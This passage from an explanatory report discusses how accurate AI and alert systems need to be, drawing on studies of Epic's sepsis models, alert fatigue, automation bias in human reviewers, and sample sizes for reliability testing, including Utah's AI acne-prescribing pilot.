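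An alert can also fail to reach anyone. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers two Houston hospitals where the alert appeared only when a clinician opened the patient's chart. A patient in the waiting room could have a high score that nobody saw.

The SCREEN trial shows how staff in five Saudi hospitals responded to a sepsis alert. The alert went to the bedside nurse, the charge nurse and the medical team, and the trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, required the bedside nurse and a doctor to acknowledge it. According to Critical Care Reviews, nurses did so for 73% of the patients with alerts and doctors for 72%. Only 14% of these patients had a lactate test, a blood test used to assess sepsis, in the next 12 hours. Some of the untested patients will have had false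 alarms, so not all of the missing tests were due to neglect.

### Epic's first sepsis model

Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the first version of Epic's sepsis model, which scores each patient from 0 to 100. In 2021 University of Michigan researchers published a test of it on 38,455 hospitalisations at their own medical centre in 2018 and 2019, counting any score of 6 or more as an alert. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute reports that 2,552 of these hospitalisations involved sepsis and that the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%. Of the 6,971 hospitalisations with alerts, 843 involved sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%.

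When this model raised no alert, nurses had little reason to be less watchful for sepsis. Among all the patients, 6.6% had sepsis, and among those without an alert, 5.4% still did, a difference of about one percentage point.

Net benefit weighs correct alerts against false alarms at a chosen decision threshold to show when the alerts were worth having. The last three columns give net benefit per 1,000 hospitalisations.

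| | Correct alerts | False alarms | Miss costs 5 false alarms | Miss costs 10 | Miss costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's model | 843 | 6,128 | −9.9 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
| Alert on everyone | 2,552 | 35,903 | −120.4 | −27.0 | 19.7 |
| Alert on no one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model beats both alternatives only within a narrow range, where a miss is as bad as about 7 to 17 false alarms (thresholds from 12.1% down to 5.4%). Someone who thinks of a false alarm as five wasted minutes and a miss as a possible death would probably put the ratio well above 17. Checking every patient would then be better than using these alerts, if the hospital had enough staff.

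The calculation leaves out what doctors do without the software. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that 60% of the 1,709 missed patients still got antibiotics in time, which leaves about 684 who got neither an alert nor timely treatment. Of the 843 patients with a correct alert, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics. In total, doctors were late in treating about 867 patients, and the model flagged 21% of them. The other 660 correct alerts were for patients who got prompt treatment, though a few of those might have waited longer without the alerts.

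The table also counts each hospitalisation once, however many times the alert appeared. If staff had reassessed patients every time the score passed 6, they would have had to evaluate 109 patients to find one who would develop sepsis in the next four hours.

Epic disputed the study. According to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had chosen a low cut-off, which suits a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, and that a higher one would suit ward doctors and nurses. It also said the model would probably have identified the 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. A higher cut-off would reduce false alarms, but it would also miss more patients, because it could only have lowered the sensitivity of 33%. Epic later acknowledged the same trade-off in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis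 model less timely, study finds*, saying that a lower threshold gives more timely alerts.

Epic and the Michigan researchers also defined sepsis differently. Epic had developed its model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and dated onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, objects that such a model learns to predict which cases clinicians will recognise as sepsis, and when. His team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and ignored scores produced after a clinician had acted.

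With Epic's definition of sepsis, the model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it 76% to 83% of the time. With the Michigan definition, it did so 63% of the time, while random guessing would give 50%. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong. But hospitals buy an alert to find the patients their doctors haven't noticed, and the Michigan definition comes closer to measuring how well the model does that.

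### An alert that comes too late

The same model can look good or useless depending on which scores researchers count. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, which covered 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and kept the cut-off at 6.

| Scores counted | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Ranks a pair of patients correctly |
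|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 79% | 16% | 87% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 38% | 8% | 62% |
| Only those before any sign that doctors had begun to test or treat for it | 20% | 5% | 47% |

In the last row, the model does slightly worse than a coin flip. One reason is that its inputs include doctors' orders. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the score can rise and trigger an alert about what the doctor already suspects. The last row is a slightly harsh test, since an early order for a blood test doesn't prove that anyone suspected sepsis. Earlier scores are also based on less information.

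Timing matters just as much in the Houston study, which covered 145,885 emergency visits in 2023. Of the 5,433 patients who had sepsis during their stay, 2,253 (41.5%) had an alert at some point, but only 550 had one in the six hours before sepsis began, the window that Epic recommends. Ostermayer and colleagues give the sensitivity for that window as 14.7%, or 550 out of 3,730. They leave out of that total the 1,703 patients with sepsis who had alerts only outside the window, and count them as false alarms instead. Counting them as misses lowers the sensitivity to 10.1%. Neither calculation counts an alert eight hours before sepsis as a success, though it could still have been useful.

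The median warning time was 0 minutes, because half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after its onset. According to the paper, the other half, about 1,126 patients, had an alert in the six hours before onset. This conflicts with the figure of 550, so the exact number of timely alerts is unclear.

The model's negative predictive value in Houston was 97.7%, about the same as the 98% the researchers found when they simulated random alerts. As with DERM, the skin cancer system, the figure is high mainly because the condition is rare, so it is not in itself a good reason to trust the absence of an alert.

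### Other hospitals and a newer version

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools, covering more than 2.3 million patients. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, Epic's first sepsis model rated the patient with sepsis as higher risk 65% of the time on average, with a range of 54% to 72% across hospitals. Epic's tools for predicting readmission and the end of life also performed worse than the company reported. But its deterioration index, which predicts death or an unplanned move to intensive care, ranked pairs correctly 79% of the time, close to the 80% Epic reported.

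The 65% is less reliable than you would expect from the number of patients. It is an average of three studies, two of which used records from the same Michigan hospital over overlapping dates, so it probably counts some patients twice. For one of the Michigan studies, Patel and colleagues used the middle row of the table above. Using the top row would have raised the average, and using the bottom row would have lowered it.

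Epic told TechTarget (*Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*) that most of the 22 studies tested first-generation models. Epic's second sepsis model, which each hospital can train on its own patients, is clearly better than the first. Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new one ranked pairs of patients correctly 82% to 92% of the time, and the old one 65% to 84%. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old version, while 95 had the new one.

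The researchers set each health system's cut-off so that the new model would catch 60% of sepsis cases. The cut-off was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's cut-off could miss far more patients than it expected. Between 13% and 26% of the patients with alerts had sepsis. The median warning time before sepsis ranged from about 2 to 10 hours.

The 60% excludes the patients who had no usable score in their first hour. If they count as misses, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's sepsis cases. These patients were ill when they arrived, so doctors may already have been at the bedside for many of them, but a hospital still shouldn't tell its staff that the software catches 60% of cases.

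By the same net-benefit reasoning, again excluding those patients, the new model is worth using in Michigan if a miss is as bad as roughly 7 to 49 false alarms. The old model's range was 7 to 17. The comparison is rough because the two studies defined sepsis differently, but with the wider range, people who disagree about how bad a miss is could more easily agree to use the new model.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the new version silently in nine Massachusetts hospitals, so its alerts could not affect what doctors did. The same 198,494 hospital visits included 5,832 with sepsis under one standard definition, 3,881 under a second and 2,366 under a third. A hospital therefore can't count the cases its software misses until it has chosen a definition.

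The model caught 82% of sepsis cases under the first definition at a cut-off that balanced missed cases against false alerts. More than a fifth of all visits reached that cut-off, and only 11% of those visits involved sepsis. No more than half of the alerts were right at any cut-off. The model held up much better than its predecessor when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors ordered blood cultures or antibiotics, but its ranking accuracy fell from 89% to 75% when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test.

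### Whether patients do better

Few studies test whether alerts save lives. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only 3 of 11 studies measured patient outcomes or care after a hospital began using the alerts.

SCREEN, a randomised trial of 60,055 patients, tested an alert that didn't use machine learning. The alert appeared when a patient had at least two of three warning signs, in breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state. Wards switched it on in a random order, and the researchers compared patients before and after the switch. In the raw figures, 3.2% of patients died with the alert on and 3.1% with it off. After adjustment for differences between wards and over time, the risk of death was 15% lower with the alert.

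That adjustment matters a lot because the trial ran during the COVID-19 pandemic, and 11.8% of patients in the alert group had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% in the other group. The adjustment is reasonable, but a benefit that appears only after adjustment is less certain than one visible in the raw figures. Patients in the alert group were also more likely to catch *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection linked to antibiotics, so false alarms may have harmed patients as well as taking up staff time.

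*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a smaller randomised trial with a clearer result. It involved 598 emergency patients with sepsis, and the alert also notified a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3, and the median number of days alive and out of hospital in the following four weeks rose from 22.5 to 24.1.

Other encouraging results come from studies without random assignment. Ya Libnan's *When every minute matters* (2026) reports that COMPOSER, a system at UC San Diego, was associated with a 17% relative reduction in hospital deaths among more than 6,200 patients with sepsis. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that with another system, TREWS, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when staff acted on the alert within three hours than when they did not.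 Staff may have been slower with patients whose symptoms were confusing, and those patients may have been more likely to die anyway. The TREWS comparison also excludes patients the system missed, because it covers only those who had an alert. *Digital innovation in healthcare* found that deaths fell significantly, after allowing for existing trends, in two of three NHS trusts in England that introduced sepsis screening.

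The death rate can also fall without the alert saving anyone. Suppose a hospital normally diagnoses 100 patients with sepsis, of whom 20 die. A new alert leads doctors to diagnose 50 more people with mild sepsis, one of whom dies. The death rate among sepsis patients drops from 20% to 14%, even if just as many people die as would have without the alert. Dutta and colleagues raise this concern about a study in which the odds of dying from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced an alert based on Epic's model.

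Results for children are less certain. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) covers about 268,000 emergency visits before two hospital sites introduced a sepsis alert and about 331,000 afterwards. The model was less accurate than its vendor had reported. After the alert was introduced, children with sepsis got fluids about 17 minutes sooner and antibiotics about 10 minutes sooner, though the difference for antibiotics was of borderline statistical significance. The share of children with sepsis who died within 30 days fell from 6.1% (45 of 741) to 4.7% (52 of 1,114), which could be due to chance.

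These results suggest that the response to an alert matters at least as much as the model. SCREEN's rule was crude, but it came with a set procedure for assessing the patient. A hospital can also remove the step where someone reads an alert and decides whether to call the rapid response team. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) describes a system that called the team automatically. Inpatient deaths were lower with the system, though this too was an association.

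### How more alerts can mean more misses

Lowering the cut-off for an alert always flags at least as many ill patients as before, but fewer of them may get help because staff tend to ignore alerts when most of them are false. This tendency is called alert fatigue.

| | High cut-off | Low cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis who have an alert | 60 | 80 |
| False alarms | 240 | 1,520 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 20% | 5% |
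| Share of alerts that staff respond to | 90% | 60% |
| Patients with sepsis who get a response | 54 | 48 |

The lower cut-off raises the software's sensitivity from 60% to 80%, but six fewer patients get help because staff respond to a smaller share of alerts. More patients would get help than before only if staff responded to more than 67.5% of alerts.

The cut-off also affects which patients are missed. Staff ignore 6 of the 60 highest-scoring patients with the high cut-off, but 24 with the low one if they ignore alerts at random. The low cut-off lets the software flag some additional borderline cases, but more of the patients with the strongest warning signs wait. If those patients are the sickest, counting only the number of misses understates the added harm.

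Workload and fatigue, not just carelessness, can lead staff to ignore alerts. Wong and colleagues estimate that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts from Epic's newer model to catch one case of sepsis in the next 12 hours. At five minutes each, that is roughly two to three hours that a nurse can't spend on other patients. Even correct alerts can cause fatigue if they mostly concern patients whom doctors are already treating. The studies of Epic's models measured the alerts but not how staff responded, so they show that the burden is heavy but not how many patients it harmed.

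A hospital can reduce the burden without raising the cut-off for everyone. It could send low-scoring alerts to a dedicated team and only high-scoring ones to ward nurses, much as Epic suggested in 2021. It could also suppress alerts for patients already on treatment, or silence repeat alerts for eight hours after the first. Wong and colleagues found that silencing repeat alerts greatly reduced their number but didn't make them more accurate. A patient whose first alert was a false alarm may also become seriously ill during the eight hours, so an exception for a sharp rise in the score would help.

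### Weapon scanners and health chatbots

Misses are even harder to count when the danger is rarer. Suppose a school scans 1,000 pupils every morning for 180 days, and on 6 occasions a pupil is carrying a knife. The scanner detects 5 of the 6 and gives a false alarm for 2% of the other scans. That is about 3,600 false alarms a year, or 20 every morning, and only about one alarm in 720 is real. A guard who properly searches every flagged bag will find five knives, but if months of finding laptops and water bottles lead the guard to wave half of the flagged pupils through, the guard will find only two or three.

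The school notices false alarms because pupils queue and parents complain. But if the scanner misses a knife and the pupil takes it home unused, nobody finds out. The school will therefore be under pressure to make the scanner less sensitive, without any figures for how many more weapons it would miss. It could estimate this by having staff carry dummy weapons through at random, which would also test the guards.

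When a health chatbot misses an emergency, the user still gets an answer. Suppose a man asks which stretches will ease an ache in his jaw and left arm after gardening. The chatbot lists stretches that are sensible for a strained muscle but doesn't mention that he may be having a heart attack. This may be worse than no answer, since he now has a plan that doesn't involve a doctor. A tester who asked "Is this an emergency?" might never find the problem, because that question mentions a possibility the man hasn't considered.

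A chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would never miss an emergency, so a useful test has to include harmless complaints too. If a missed heart attack is as bad as 500 needless trips to hospital, the chatbot should send people whenever their chance of having a heart attack is above about 0.2%. Nearly all of them will turn out to be fine. Someone it has already sent to hospital twice for nothing may well stay at home the third time.

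## How much human review lowers the accuracy needed

Hospitals, law firms and benefits offices often justify using an imperfect system by saying that a person will check its output. The more of the system's errors that person catches, the less accurate the system needs to be.

### The errors that remain

Residual error is what is left after the review:

residual error = system's error rate × share of errors the reviewer misses

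If a system is wrong 5% of the time and the reviewer catches 80% of its errors, 1% of the final outputs are wrong. Suppose the organisation then buys a system that is wrong only 1% of the time. Finding an error in about every 25 outputs gave the reviewer a reason to keep looking, but a reviewer who finds almost none may start to skim. If the reviewer now catches only 40% of errors, 0.6% of the final outputs are wrong, so the final error rate has fallen by less than half even though the system's own error rate has fallen by four-fifths.

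The formula also gives the accuracy a system needs. If an organisation can accept a residual error rate of 1%, the system can be wrong 5% of the time with a reviewer who catches 80% of errors, but only about 1.7% of the time with one who catches 40%. An organisation that assumes its reviewer catches 80% when the actual figure is 40% will have three times as many errors as it planned for.

Reviewers can also replace a correct output with a wrong one, which the formula leaves out. Suppose 1,000 outputs contain 10 errors. A reviewer who corrects 4 of them but spoils 5 of the 990 correct outputs leaves 11 errors, one more than if there had been no review. This matters more as systems improve, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to spoil.

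### What it takes to catch an error

To catch and correct an error, a reviewer needs time, access to the source, enough knowledge to form an independent view, and the authority to overrule the system. The error also has to be visible in the output. *From model failure to system harm* gives a similar list for clinicians and says that having one present is not enough. Reviewers are more likely to defer to a system when its output is hard to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

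| Error | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Invented policy text | A rule that sounds plausible | The current policy, and time to establish that it contains no such rule |
| Unsupported citation | A claim and a link | Time to read the source |
| Wrong score | A number | The data behind it, and the skill to make a separate estimate |
| Missed alert | Nothing | A separate check of patients who have no alert |

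A policy chatbot usually answers customers directly, so no employee sees an invented rule before the customer does. Unsupported citations are the easiest of the four errors to review, because the reviewer can open the source.

As with the software that flags possible prediabetes, reviewing alerts removes false alarms but can't catch cases that were never flagged, so it doesn't lower the sensitivity a hospital needs. Nurses could examine the unflagged patients too, but then they would be screening every patient themselves, which the software is meant to make unnecessary.

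Reviewers of written work also have trouble noticing what is missing. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, points out that a lawyer can check an invented case against a database, but nothing in a draft shows that the AI left out an important case, so the lawyer can find the omission only by redoing the research. AI reviewers have similar trouble. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information.

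### Professionals with right and wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six suggestions. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. About 70% of participants chose to use the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

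Some of that difference may come from having fewer correct suggestions rather than from being misled by flawed ones. The doctors who got flawed suggestions also got three fewer correct ones, and the trial had no group without AI to show how much that mattered.

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits 45 difficult multiple-choice questions each about food stamps. Thirty-one caseworkers had no help, and 94 saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot whose accuracy the researchers set between 53% and 100%. On the 35 questions that sometimes came with a wrong suggestion, caseworkers were right 38% of the time without help, 73% with a correct suggestion and about 19% with a wrong one. On the easiest questions, wrong suggestions cut accuracy from 75% to about 30%.

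The caseworkers did little to make up for a poor chatbot. They scored 49% alone, 57% with chatbots that were 53% to 73% accurate, and 76% with chatbots that were 96% to 100% accurate. They would have scored far higher with the most accurate chatbots if they had accepted every suggestion. But they couldn't tell good chatbots from bad ones, since the correlation between a chatbot's accuracy and their opinion of it was 0.04. The researchers had also asked them not to look anything up, so they couldn't check the rules as they could at work.

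Caseworkers agreed with accurate and inaccurate chatbots about equally often. This does not support the idea that reviewers become less careful when errors get rarer, although one sitting of 45 questions is probably too short for anyone to become complacent.

Doctors who could see the sources were better at spotting errors, but not good enough to improve on the software. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues had 46 doctors answer dermatology questions alone. The doctors then saw the answer and sources from a retrieval system called CORA, rated whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. We can also use the paper's counts to calculate how well the doctors reviewed CORA's answers.

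| | Doctor's final answer right | Doctor's final answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 577 | 67 | 644 |
| CORA wrong | 31 | 61 | 92 |
| Total | 608 | 128 | 736 |

CORA alone was wrong 12.5% of the time, while the doctors were wrong 17.4% of the time after seeing its answers. They avoided about a third of its errors but ended up with a wrong answer in about a tenth of the cases where it was right. CORA did make the doctors more accurate, which is what a hospital needs to know when deciding whether to give them an assistant. But a hospital relying on doctors to make a weak system safe needs them to make fewer errors with the system than it makes alone, and these doctors made more.

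*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three other randomised trials with similar results, in which doctors working with AI did not automatically do better than AI alone. The trials used written cases, however. At a bedside, a doctor can examine the patient and may notice something missing from the written description.

### Where review worked

Review seems to work better when the reviewer has the evidence at hand and knows how to read it. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists assessed lung samples with and without AI. The software displayed a wrong answer in 120 of 5,264 readings, or 2.3%. Only 12 of those readings met the paper's strict definition of harm from adopting the software's error. The pathologists may have got some of the remaining 108 wrong for other reasons, so they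 may have caught fewer than 90% of the errors. Still, the result suggests that experts can stay alert even when a system is rarely wrong.

Results were less encouraging in another pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), where experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a sample. In 560 assessments with AI, they replaced a correct judgement with the AI's wrong one 38 times and a wrong judgement with the AI's correct one 29 times. Time pressure did not make them adopt the AI's wrong judgements more often, but their estimates were further off when they did.

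Experience gives reviewers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, 20 trainee radiologists assessed written breast-imaging cases with AI risk estimates. The more advanced trainees were much less prone to automation bias, though the paper says larger studies need to confirm this. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older mammography experiment in which wrong suggestions cut accuracy from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers had first shown everyone ten correct suggestions to build confidence in the system, as a good product would in its first weeks of use.

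### How much should a lawyer check?

Trials that give practising lawyers deliberately wrong advice are harder to find. The closest evidence comes from law students at the University of Minnesota. According to TaxProf Blog, using AI early tended to improve their weak first drafts and make excellent ones worse.

Courts nevertheless rely heavily on lawyers' review. A model rule that New York judges have been able to adopt since June 2026 requires anyone who files a document prepared with AI to "carefully review" it. The American Bar Association says the right amount of checking depends on the tool and the task, and lets lawyers check less if earlier testing gives them good reason to rely on the results. Williams argues that lawyers can't apply this standard, because nobody has measured how often each tool fails at each legal task, how serious the failures are and how easily a reviewer would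 notice them.

Suppose a draft makes 60 statements about what past cases decided, and each takes ten minutes to check, or ten hours in total. If the tool misstates one case in five, the lawyer should check every statement. If it misstates one in 5,000, a few spot checks may be enough for an internal memo. Without knowing the error rate, the lawyer can't tell whether relying on spot checks is sensible or negligent.

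Williams thinks courts and bar associations have filled the gap with procedures such as training, checklists and written policies. In the fee dispute in Aberdeen, Mississippi, where the judge removed all four lawyers, one firm already had a policy requiring lawyers to verify AI output. The people least able to test tools, including legal aid offices and people representing themselves, have to do much of the testing.

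This argument is convincing for misread and missing cases but weaker for invented ones. A lawyer can catch invented cases by looking up every case in a filing, so the tool's error rate hardly matters for them. Williams also goes too far in saying that statistical methods don't apply to generated documents because each is unique. Doctors use error rates even though every patient is unique. Researchers could check a random sample of statements from many drafts. The resulting error rate would help a lawyer decide how much to check, although it couldn't show which statements were wrong.

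### The strike on a school in Minab

A disputed military case shows why a person's approval does not prove that review worked. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit a school in the town of Minab. More than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children, according to Erfan (2026). *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in an internal Pentagon review blamed outdated satellite images, flawed intelligence, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI.

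AI's part in the strike remains unsettled. Bloomberg reported that Maven, Palantir's targeting system, had recommended the site (EconoTimes, 2026, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, 2026, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*). Members of Congress demanded the Pentagon's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had not released them by 26 November (Newsweek, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

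David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes that a human made the final decision, but the person who approved the target could still have relied too much on AI. If that person had only the same outdated images as the software, even a careful check might have missed the school.

### Designing the review

One way to make a reviewer independent is to have them answer without seeing the system's output, and have somebody else settle any disagreement. In Chanda and colleagues' data, the unaided doctors and CORA were both wrong in 44 of the 736 decisions. If a third person had settled every disagreement correctly, at most 44 errors (6%) would have remained, instead of 128. In practice, that person would have made some mistakes, and would have had to consider at least 219 decisions (about 30%).

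Having reviewers answer first doesn't fully protect against AI errors if they can then change their answers. In this study, the doctors had already recorded the correct answer in 48 of the cases where CORA was wrong, but they abandoned it in 17. Independence also has limits, because some of the same questions were probably hard for both the doctors and CORA. Both were wrong more often than the roughly 27 times expected if their errors had been unrelated.

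The extra reader can be another AI system. In Litvak's test, the best single system caught 71 of the 100 planted errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The test didn't count false alarms, which can be a serious problem. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) had GPT-5 look for errors they had inserted into legal briefs. It found 84.4% of them, but its combined score for precision and recall was only 55.0%, which implies that about six in ten of its warnings were false. It also did worse on subtler errors.

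When staff can't check everything properly, they can check the riskiest outputs. Suppose an office handles 10,000 cases, the system gets 500 wrong, and staff have time to check 2,000 carefully and catch 80% of the errors in them. If they choose cases at random, 420 errors remain. If they can pick 2,000 cases that contain 300 of the errors, 260 remain. If they skim all 10,000 and catch 30% of the errors, 350 remain. Checking by risk leaves the fewest errors here, but only because the office can predict where errors are. It should still check a few low-risk cases at random, or it would never learn about the 200 errors among them.

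Requiring reviewers to open the sources helps most when the source plainly fails to support the answer. When CORA was wrong, doctors who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases where they saw no support in its sources, but in only 8 of 23 where a source seemed to support CORA's answer. These numbers are small, and the misleading sources may have come with harder questions. Viewing sources can also keep reviewers from adopting a correct answer. Doctors who started with a wrong answer adopted CORA's correct one 77% of the time when a source seemed to support it, but 34% of the time when none did.

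A warning can direct reviewers to the outputs that most need checking. In the randomised trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 72 doctors saw ChatGPT's suggestions for six cases, with deliberate errors in three. Doctors who also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each suggestion, based on the average judgement of three other language models, scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't show which of the two cues helped. The rating could also mislead doctors if all three models shared ChatGPT's mistake. That is more likely with errors that language models make themselves than with errors that researchers insert on purpose.

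Planting known errors among the outputs lets an organisation measure what share its reviewers catch, and may keep them alert. Suppose the organisation using the system that is wrong 1% of the time planted errors in about one of every 20 outputs. If this kept the reviewers' catch rate at 80% instead of 40%, the residual error would be 0.2% instead of 0.6%. The organisation would have to remove every planted error before anyone acted on it, and pay for the time reviewers spend on them. The planted errors also need to resemble the real ones. If they are mostly misspelled names and impossible dates, reviewers may catch nearly all of them while still missing misread cases and omitted facts.

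## Testing whether a system meets the required level

Once an organisation has worked out how accurate a system must be, with or without a reviewer, it has to test whether the system is that accurate. A few dozen trial runs can't show this, and even a few hundred may not be enough when the errors are serious.

### What a reliability claim must state

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim, such as "99% reliable", needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions it covers, and documented evidence. They call these three parts the reliability triangle. A shop might claim, for example, that its chatbot states a wrong rule in fewer than 1% of its answers to written English questions about returns under the current policy. Its evidence might be that two employees checked 299 randomly chosen answers and found no errors. If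 the shop changes its policy or the chatbot starts answering in French, that evidence doesn't cover the new answers.

The definition of failure can change the result. Pan and colleagues count a response as a success if the system detects that it lacks support for an answer and abstains or hands over to a person. If the shop uses this definition, it should also report how many questions the chatbot answers, because a chatbot that always abstained would get a perfect score. Pan and colleagues also count a right answer as a failure if it rests on unsound reasoning. That matters for an agent, which may use the same reasoning to take a wrong action next time, but not much for a customer who only wanted to know the closing time.

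### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a system has an error rate of p and its errors are independent. The chance that it gets through n cases without an error is (1 − p)^n. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below p, a tester needs enough cases that a system with an error rate of p would have at most a 5% chance of a perfect score:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

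| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed with no errors | Cases needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

If a system makes no errors in n independent test cases, the test rules out error rates above roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for the error rate p, since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. With one error the limit is about 4.7/n, so a single error in 300 cases raises it from 1% to 1.6%.

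The tester has to set the number of cases and the number of errors allowed before starting. A system with an error rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing the 299-case test, which allows no errors, but if its developer can retake the test with new cases, the chance of passing at least once in ten attempts is 40%. A system with an error rate of 0.1%, ten times better than required, will still fail the 299-case test about 26% of the time. If the tester instead plans for 473 cases and allows one error, this system fails only about 8% of the time.

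Testing for misses takes longer because only cases where the condition is present can reveal a miss. To show that infection software misses fewer than 1% of infections, a hospital needs 299 infected patients, and the software must flag every one. If 2% of patients are infected, the hospital would need about 15,000 patients to find that many. It would be much quicker to take 299 past infections from its records but, as with sepsis, the records leave out infections that nobody recognised.

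### Utah's acne prescriptions

In October 2026, Nolla Health's AI system began prescribing acne treatments to adults in Utah under a one-year pilot with three stages of review. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for patients up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample. Other accounts differ slightly. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) quotes the company as saying that two doctors approve each of the first prescriptions and that the final sample is 10% a month. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the second stage covers about 500 further patients, which would bring the total for the first two stages to about 600.

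If the doctors find no errors in 100 cases, the error rate could still be as high as about 3%. If they find none in 500, it could be as high as about 0.6%. The pilot's own target is looser, at 95% agreement with doctors. To move to the next stage, the system must meet that target with no serious adverse events and get written approval from the state. Five disagreements in the first 100 cases would meet the target, but the true disagreement rate could still be as high as about 10%.

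That is probably good enough for choosing between acne creams. The system can pick only from preapproved treatments, and it doesn't prescribe oral drugs or treat severe acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The wrong cream will usually cause sore skin or waste a few weeks. Patients also have weekly check-ins and can message a doctor, so somebody is likely to notice a mistake.

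The pilot is too small to show much about rare and serious errors. Suppose 1 patient in 1,000 has a skin cancer that looks like a stubborn spot. There is a 61% chance that none of the first 500 patients has one, so the system could finish the second stage with a perfect record without being tested on whether it would send such a patient to a doctor. Seeing no serious adverse events in 100 patients rules out only rates above 3%, which is far too high for an acne treatment.

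Nolla also says that, in earlier real cases, clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations, and its chief medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases. If the 96% came from 10,000 cases, clinicians could have disagreed with nearly 400 recommendations, and it would be more useful to know how many of those would have hurt someone.

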